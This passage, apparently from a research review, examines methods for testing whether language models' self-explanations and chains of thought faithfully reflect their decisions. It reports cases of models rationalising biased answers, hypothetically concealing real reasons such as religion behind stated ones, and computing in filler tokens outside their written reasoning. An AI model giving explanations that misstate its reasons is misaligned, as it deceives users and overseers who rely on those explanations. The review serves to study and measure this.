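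The researchers ruled out several simple causes of the failed edits. With Llama 3.3 70B, they reworded the prediction task 50 times, and 91.4% of the failures persisted under every wording, so a shifting decision boundary was not the cause. Arithmetic was not the cause either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four candidate inputs 98–100% of the time. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B often discussed the boundary of some external model and never checked how it would itself answer the edited question. Explicitly instructing it to do so raised its validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation.

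This is some of the clearest evidence that models can lack detailed knowledge of their own decisions, because the researchers knew the right answer in every case. But none of the models is current, and few users would ask for a counterfactual and specify the exact distance measure.

Larger models do much better when any edit that flips the answer counts as a success. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran the counterfactual check on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using film reviews and e-SNLI. With the basic prompt, the share of edits that flipped the answer ranged from 3% to 95%. Across prompts and tasks, this share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

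Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The tasks may explain the difference. Changing "dull" to "engaging" reverses a review for almost any competent reader, so a capable model can succeed through its general language ability, but it can't work out from general knowledge at what age its own income prediction changes. The lowest flip rates are also hard to interpret, because a small model that labels nearly every review positive will do so regardless of the edit.

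Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the words that led to an answer and then change only those words. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and fell in 9, which gives only mixed support to their conclusion that listing the words first makes explanations less faithful. The rate fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, which suggests that the words these models listed did not fully account for their answers.

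### Feeding an edited explanation back to the model

In all these counterfactual checks, the model edits the original input. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, adapted the method of Madsen and colleagues so that it edits the explanation instead:

1. The model answers a question with its own explanation supplied as a paragraph of context.
2. The model edits the explanation, as little as possible, so that it supports a different answer.
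3. In a fresh session, the model answers the same question with the edited explanation as context.
4. If the answer changes to the new one, the original explanation counts as faithful.

This test seems to measure whether the model follows the text it is given. Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan because of the postcode but gives low income as the reason. The edited explanation states that income is high enough, and the model approves the loan. The false explanation therefore passes the test, as it would if another model had written it.

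The test can also label an accurate explanation unfaithful. If a model solves a sum correctly and describes its steps accurately, any edited version that reaches a different answer must contain an error. If the model detects the error and keeps its answer, the test labels its explanation unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues' version avoids both problems because the changed CV is a new case, which the model has to judge without being told the reason for the verdict.

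Dhaini and colleagues apply the test in a way that further weakens the link to the original decision. They selected questions the model had answered wrongly and had it write new explanations for the correct answers, so these explanations cannot describe how the model reached its original answers.

Dhaini and colleagues wanted to choose explanations to include as worked examples in prompts, and responsiveness to text might be useful for that. On average, choosing explanations that passed raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points over choosing at random. On GSM8K, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral 7B's by 41. They caution that the score depends on the model's ability to write and interpret the edit. A simple control would be to give the model edited explanations from a different model. If its answers changed as often, the score would have little to do with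 self-explanation. Dependence on supplied text matters more for a chain of thought, because the chain of thought is in the model's context when it answers.

### Opposite explanations for related questions

A tester can also compare two explanations with each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for questions that would lead a model to contradict an explanation it had already given. They did this for an e-SNLI model in four steps:

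1. The model explains its answer to an ordinary question.
2. A program writes contradictory versions of the explanation, either by deleting "not" or by moving its contents into a template for another answer. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", for example, becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations, proposes a new second sentence that might lead the model to write the contradictory version. The first sentence stays the same.
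4. The model answers the new question, and the program checks whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory versions.

In one case, a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in mid-air. When asked whether he is outside in the snow, the model answered "entailment" and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." When asked only whether he is outside, it answered "contradiction" and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

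The search started from 9,824 test questions and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 82% of the new questions to be realistic, which implies about 443 valid pairs, or 4.5% of the starting questions. The true number of contradictions could be much higher, because the program required an exact match and would miss any paraphrase. But the researchers searched by hand three times and found none, so ordinary users might rarely have seen one.

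When a model's explanations contradict each other, something is wrong, but the explanations may still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that is asked whether a picture contains an animal and answers yes, "because there is a dog in the image". Asked whether the same picture contains a husky, it answers no, "because there is no dog in the image". The model may have detected the dog the first time and missed it the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's image recognition.

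The design of the snowboarding model makes a similar reading plausible. It used the original form of explain-then-predict, in which a separate network chooses the answer from the explanation alone. So although the model was unreliable about snowboarding, its answer "contradiction" did depend on its false statement that snowboarding is not done outside.

Modern models allow a simpler comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models on pairs of comparison questions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a tester might ask whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and then, in a separate conversation, whether the Elbe is longer. The models sometimes gave incompatible answers, such as "no" to both, and supported each with a plausible chain of thought. The paper attributes this to implicit biases tied to the wording of the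 question. On this account, a model favours one answer from the start and then writes reasoning to justify it, without mentioning the bias.

As with the dog, the model might instead have recalled different facts on the two occasions. If it recalled the Rhine as shorter in one conversation and longer in the other, each chain of thought could accurately describe how it reached its answer. The paper reports several lines of evidence against this as the main explanation, though it does not trace the process inside the models. The direction of the errors helps to distinguish the two explanations. Random recall errors should produce "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both, while a bias tied to the wording would favour one of these results across many pairs with the same wording.

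Reversed questions don't require a planted hint or an edited fact, so they can reveal problems in ordinary use. But they detect a problem only when a model's answers contradict each other. A model that always picked the river with the more familiar name would answer both questions consistently, and it could cite the rivers' lengths to justify each answer even though they played no part in its choice.

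## Predicting the model's other answers from its explanation

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers after reading its explanation. The observer, or predictor, can be a person or another language model. For example, a loan officer who reads that a bank's model refused an applicant "because income is too low" can use this explanation to predict the model's decisions on other applicants.

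Most of the tests described so far use a fixed rule, such as a word search, to decide whether a new answer fits an explanation. A predictor can also recognize paraphrases and apply general principles. But predictors also rely on their own knowledge and make their own errors, and they might have guessed the answer without any explanation.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest version, the predictor guesses the model's answer to the same question the explanation is about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a predictor can succeed at this without learning anything about the model's reasons, because the question may be easy to guess or the explanation may give away the answer. One of their questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion"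 as the options. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which practically states the answer.

Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), has the predictor answer three times: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the predictor is right with both and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the same for the question alone. If the predictor is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Then

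$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{non-leaking}} (a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{leaking}} (a_i - b_i)\right],$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the predictor's accuracy by 2 percentage points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. Overall accuracy rises by 0.8 points, but LAS is −4, because the two groups have equal weight.

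Hase and colleagues used T5-base as the predictor and trained it on the answers of the model under test. With one model's explanations, the predictor got 99.97% of e-SNLI answers right, yet the explanations' LAS was only 4.3 points on e-SNLI and −1.3 on CoS-E. The best method wrote an explanation for each possible answer before a classifier chose an answer. It scored 6.7 on e-SNLI and 10.3 on CoS-E, compared with 4.3 and 14.7 for human explanations of human answers.

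The best predictor of a high crowdworker rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. LAS had no clear relationship to the ratings. Three of the researchers also did the prediction task themselves on 600 items, and their item-level scores correlated only moderately with T5-base's (0.29).

The equal weighting can give a few explanations a large share of the score. The researchers estimate that 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak. In a sample of 1,000, the 30 that don't leak would determine half the score, so each would count about 32 times as much as a leaking one. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage may overwhelm the adjustment. The leakage label is also unreliable, because a predictor choosing among three options will sometimes guess correctly from an explanation that doesn't reveal the answer.

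### Precision and generality

Asking about a different question largely avoids the problem. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 says that it isn't. The explanation is sensible, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 will behave.

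Chen and colleagues call a new question simulatable if the explanation lets the predictor infer an answer to it. Let $C^*$ be the set of simulatable questions for one explanation, $h(x')$ the predicted answer to question $x'$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x') = M(x')\big].$$

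Simulation generality is the variety of questions that the explanation covers:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs of different questions in } C^*,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are, for example by the words they share. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general. In the experiments, generality and precision were almost uncorrelated.

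Language models wrote the new questions. For StrategyQA, human annotators then judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each one, and found that it did for just under 60% of them. For the second task, picking which of two replies to an online post people had preferred, GPT-4 made the predictions. The table gives precision in percent.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
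|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferred reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Both models are now far out of date, but the study's checks are still useful. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure detects bad explanations.

Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). Noise in the plausibility ratings cannot fully explain this, because different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more informative about the model. They may be right, but the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares just four explanations of each question, and the precision of each one is estimated from a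 handful of yes-or-no predictions. That much noise would pull the measured correlation towards zero even if precision and plausibility were related.

### What the predictor would have guessed anyway

A precision of 80% on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the explanations contributed anything. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. A predictor who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would have matched the models about 76% of the time on those questions. The average precision was 79.8%, but the comparison is rough because the new questions may have been easier or harder. To measure the explanations' contribution, researchers also need to test the same predictor without them.

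The new question also has to be close to the old one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a case from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The model may compare weights exactly as its explanation implies and still give an answer the predictor didn't expect, because it has the wrong weight for a dollar bill, which actually weighs about 1 gram. The question therefore mostly tests whether the model and the predictor have the same factual information.

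Chen and colleagues told annotators to use their own knowledge to fill gaps in a model's explanation. If a model explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators should predict that it would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. A model that didn't know pigs are omnivores would then fail the test even though it followed its own explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* deals with both problems. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and a similar new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, then

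$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Suppose the loan officer predicts 70% of the model's decisions correctly without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.30.$$

The explanations removed 30% of the officer's errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean they made the predictions worse.

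Dividing by the possible gain can change how models rank. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 8.1 points and those from Gemini 3 Flash by 7.8, but Flash has the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%) because its answers were easier to predict without explanations.

The test has four steps:

1. The tester takes a record from a table, such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and turns it into a short description in words.
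2. The model under test gives a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient has heart disease, along with an explanation.
3. The tester picks another record from the same table that differs in at most two features.
4. The model answers the second question, and five predictor models try to predict that answer with and without the explanation of the first.

Using existing records avoids inventing impossible patients, and allowing records to differ in two features tests how features combine. The tester also ensures that each group of similar records contains both true outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease.

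The study used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Five contain real records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, incomes and a bank's marketing campaign. The other two contain synthetic staff records, used to predict who will leave a company, and computer-generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

All 18 models' explanations improved the predictions on average. The table shows seven of the models, with accuracy averaged over the five predictors.

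| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Scores across the 18 models range from 11.0% to 36.5%. In the Qwen family, larger models always scored higher, but the highest score overall came from a model with only 4 billion parameters. Having GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little or no difference. The test can still produce a score for more capable models than these, which date from 2025, because it does not depend on the model falling for a planted cue, as a hint test does.

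### How explanations improved the predictions

Much of the improvement came from reducing one kind of error, predicting a different answer when the model under test kept its original one. The predictors made this error in 17–39% of such cases without explanations and in 12–20% with them.

With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, the false-alarm rate fell by 18.4 points and overall accuracy rose by 11.9. If the models under test kept their answer in two-thirds of the new cases, the drop in false alarms alone would add 12.3 points to accuracy, more than the entire gain. The predictor would then have become slightly worse at spotting real changes in the answer. Under the same assumption, the drop in false alarms would also account for the whole gain of two other predictors, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini.

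*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats the correction as a benefit of explanations. It does benefit users, but an explanation could have this effect without identifying the model's reasons. For example, a paragraph of arguments for refusing a loan may make a predictor less inclined to expect an approval next time. A good control would be a baseline that always predicts the original answer. If it did as well as the five models with explanations, the explanations would have conveyed little more than that the answer was unlikely to change.

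The score also varied widely between datasets. Averaged over models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma-3-12B scored −30.4%. In a smaller experiment on BBQ, the social-bias questions that Matton and colleagues used, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma-3-27B scored 2.9%. The overall averages are therefore a poor guide to how informative the explanations are on moral and social questions, where people might have most reason to doubt them. The datasets also differ in difficulty and number of features, so subject matter may not be the only cause of the variation.

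### Misleading explanations and random answers

In the study, an explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, with most of the larger models between 6% and 9%.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 explained its trolley answer as a preference for inaction, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

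In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation called her occupation the dominant factor and also discussed the gender pay gap and her vocational degree, but did not mention her race or marital status. The model predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise the same. The pair does not show which of the two features mattered, which is a limitation of changing both at once.

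The label "highly misleading" is too strong for some of the cases it covers. It requires the predictors to be wrong with the explanation, but it includes questions they would have gotten wrong without it. It also includes cases where the model was almost as likely to give a different answer. Each model answered each question only once in the main experiment, so a surprising answer may be due to chance.

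Random answers also limit how high NSG can go. If a model approves the same loan file on half of its runs, nobody can correctly predict its decision more than half the time, however good the explanation. To find this limit, the researchers had two models answer every new question repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer to each question.

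| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Measured score as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

Both models fall well short of their limits, so randomness accounts for only part of the missing gain. But it does affect how the models compare. They look equally good on the raw score, but Qwen's explanations achieve a larger share of the gain that is possible given how erratic its answers are.

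An honest explanation of a random choice gets no credit either. GPT-5.2 once faced a dilemma in which the two groups differed only in gender, and it explained that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because it had to pick something. That may have been accurate, but to check, a tester would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the choices split evenly.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

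Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The table gives NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
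| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One case shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that a woman in an entry-level sales job will soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation puts most weight on how recently she joined, while Claude's stresses her low pay and junior post given her age and degree. A second employee is the same except that she has a postgraduate degree and has been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicts that she will stay, and Claude predicts that she will leave. All five predictors got both answers right when given each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

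The advantage is statistically significant in every family, but small. Other models' explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was about the task or how language models in general tend to approach it.

The paper attributes the remainder to privileged self-knowledge and concludes that self-explanations reveal information "inaccessible to an external observer". This information could come from the hidden reasoning that a model writes before its answer and can use when explaining. The researchers reply that the Gemma models also have an advantage, even though they don't write such reasoning. This doesn't fully rule out that source, because the study had models explain before answering in some cases and after answering in others. When a Gemma model explained first, its explanation was itself reasoning on which the answer could depend. GPT-5.2 provides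 better evidence, since its advantage was 8.9 points with reasoning switched off and 4.7–6.6 points with it on.

Even so, a model could produce this result without observing its own workings. Suppose GPT-5.2 has learned from its training data that new staff are the most likely to leave. That belief would shape both its prediction and what it writes when asked why someone might leave, so its explanation would match its decision better than Claude's would. To check whether self-observation plays a part, a tester could show GPT-5.2 its own answer as if another model had given it and ask for an explanation. If this explanation worked just as well, shared beliefs would be enough to account for the result.

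The outside models also had less information than an external observer could have. They were explaining their own answers, which happened to match those of the model under test, and they had never seen its other answers. An observer that had studied a thousand of GPT-5.2's staffing predictions might notice the emphasis on new staff and explain the decision better than GPT-5.2 does.

### People as predictors

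All five predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. It used seven follow-ups to each of 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the others were produced by set methods, such as replacing a term with a synonym, changing "all" to "some" or adding background facts. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanation and then with it.

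Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. That increase could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't justify the paper's statement that explanations "consistently improve" people's predictions. People's confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing each question a second time, but becoming much more confident while hardly becoming more accurate is bad for anyone who relies on explanations to decide when to trust a model.

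The participants' notes help to explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they never discussed. Some explanations misled people. One participant guessed correctly before seeing the explanation, then read its comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger.

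Language models seemed to benefit far more. The weaker of the two models used as predictors improved by about 31 points on average, and the stronger by about 15. These figures probably overstate the explanations' value, because the models could decline to guess. On one type of follow-up, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations may have raised its score partly by making it decline less often.

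The model predictors were also poor substitutes for people. Their yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But those annotators had passed a qualifying test and followed strict rules about logical implication, and ordinary readers may use explanations quite differently.

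The results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also depend on the strength of the predictor. The best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, an NSG of 23%. For the weakest, Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. The predictors largely agreed on which models had the better explanations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. A current frontier model might be even more accurate without explanations and have less to gain from them.

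### Comparing explanations with feature attributions

Simulatability can also be used to compare self-explanations with other methods, since a predictor can read any kind of text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares them with feature attributions put into words. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method then altered parts of each passage to find the sentence and the word that most influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

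| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in full | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Quoted sentence plus most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

These gains may have little to do with the models' reasons, because the predictor was given the first question, the model's answer, the explanation and the second question, but not the passage. An explanation that quoted the passage could therefore help by supplying the text that answers the second question. In one printed example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought mentions that the passage contains no such office, which informs the predictor about the passage but not about how the model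 reasons.

The rewording result supports the same conclusion. Paraphrasing the influential sentence removed most of the benefit, although a fluent paraphrase should be about as informative about the model's reasons as the original. A random sentence from the passage raised Llama-3-8B's score by only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the influential one. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that the attributions are informative, but it might also mean that questions about a passage tend to be about the same few sentences. Giving the predictor the whole passage in both conditions would show which explanation is right.

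The choice of predictor had a large effect here too. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor, the gain from quoting Llama's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from Llama's chain of thought stayed high at 17.9. Chains of thought from one model also helped to predict the other models' answers. Llama's chains of thought raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

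Other studies have not found that a chain of thought is far more useful than a post-hoc explanation. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference, and neither did Hong and Roth in their study with human participants. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that the Qwen models wrote for users were more useful than the models' reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

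### Free-text answers

All these tests need answers that a predictor can get exactly right. Nobody could predict the exact wording of a news summary, but a reader might predict some of its contents. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore broke each explanation into small pieces of information. If a model explains that its summary covers the key event and includes quotations, the pieces are "key event" and "quotations". A new article counts as simulatable if it contains both. Precision is then the share of the pieces that also appear in the model's summary of the new article:

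$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{pieces of the explanation found in the new output}}{\text{all pieces of the explanation}}.$$

The second task was medical advice. The explanation links a patient's details to suggestions, so the new case must include the same details and the new advice should include the same suggestions. Human annotators judged GPT-4 Turbo's explanations as follows.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
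|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

An automated version gave similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models' explanations are better on tasks that require a skill, such as summarizing, than on those that require knowledge.

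The study has no baseline without explanations, so the precision of 0.89 for summaries may reflect how predictable summaries are. Almost any competent news summary covers the key event, and a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The prompt also told the models to keep their explanations for summaries abstract and not to reveal the article's topic, which encouraged statements that would be true of most summaries.

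Medical advice could also score low even when the model's explanations are accurate. In an example from the paper, someone has chest pain when exercising, and the model might suggest a longer warm-up. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. The test still expects the original suggestions because all the original details are still there, but a good adviser would change them. Errors in breaking up the explanations may also have lowered the scores, since annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo broke up only 57% of the medical explanations correctly. As a check, the researchers had the model follow its earlier explanation when advising on the new case, and precision rose to 1.00. So advice that matches an explanation can score well, but a mismatch doesn't show that the explanation of the first case was false.

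### Averages and rare failures

Every score in this section is an average, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose the loan officer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79% with explanations, for an NSG of 0.30. The bank then changes its model so that in 1% of cases it refuses applicants because of their religion but gives their income as the reason, and the officer now gets all of those cases wrong. If the officer previously got them all right, accuracy with explanations falls to 78% and NSG to about 0.27. That drop is about as large as the margin of error on the scores of the 18 models, so the bank might well miss it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges that its metric may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. It also leaves open whether models that explain themselves informatively about diabetes and staff turnover would do so when they had a reason to conceal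 something.

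## Editing the written reasoning before the answer

A model's chain of thought is part of its input when it answers, so a tester can edit the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They ran them on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains of thought averaged four sentences.

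| Test | Change to the chain of thought | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The answer is already the same |
| Adding mistakes | Replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Have a language model that can't see the question reword the beginning, then let the original model write the rest | Accuracy falls, so the wording may have carried hidden information |
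| Filler tokens | Replace all of it with dots | Accuracy is higher than with no reasoning, so the model may do useful work that it doesn't write down |

Early answering and adding mistakes are tests for what Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning. The model writes this reasoning after its conclusion is settled but before it gives its answer, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes after the answer.

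In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the testers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that in such cases the model often picks the option closest to its result. But the closest option to 6% was 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had picked it, the test would have counted the mistake as ignored, even though the model had used it to calculate 6%.

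The score for both tests is the area over the curve (AOC). For early answering, if $m(t)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model sees a fraction $t$ of its reasoning, then

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(t)\,dt.$$

For added mistakes, $t$ is the position of the mistake. A score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
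|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning far more for algebra than for school science. Relying on the reasoning did not always help, since it barely improved accuracy on LogiQA and lowered it on HellaSwag. Some answers may also have changed by chance after a mistake was inserted, because the model sampled the rest of its reasoning again.

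Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots did not raise accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

### Filler tokens in newer models

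The result for dots no longer holds for all large models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The researchers could read intermediate results from the model's internal states at the dots. When they swapped in the states from a different question, that question's answer became much more likely.

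The effect depends on the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on multiplying four-digit numbers, with ten worked examples in the prompt. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while the names of animals or colours cut it to almost zero. Lanham and colleagues tried only dots, so even in 2023 their result was weak evidence about other fillers.

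When filler text improves a model's answers, it shows that the model can compute without writing anything meaningful, so its written reasoning may be incomplete, though not necessarily false. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, Brauer and colleagues found each intermediate value in its internal states just before the model wrote that value, so on this task, at least, the text followed the computation.

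### When the model doesn't need its reasoning

Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the mistake test by asking a model what 3! (three factorial) equals. The model writes that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3, which is 6, and answers 6. The tester then changes the 6 in the reasoning to 8. The model still answers 6, so its reasoning counts as unfaithful.

Suppose one model computes 3! by multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 internally and then writes out that calculation. Another has memorized that 3! is 6 and writes out the multiplication only because textbooks do. After the edit, the first model repeats its internal calculation and the second retrieves the memorized answer, so both output 6. They get the same test result, although only the first model's original written reasoning accurately described how it got the answer.

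Parcalabescu and Frank object that the test assumes the model needs its written reasoning to answer correctly. Their objection also weakens the conclusion about larger models. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so its answers may depend less on that reasoning even if the reasoning describes its method just as accurately.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show how much question difficulty matters. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. A language model then classified the results.

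| Dataset | Gemma's usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
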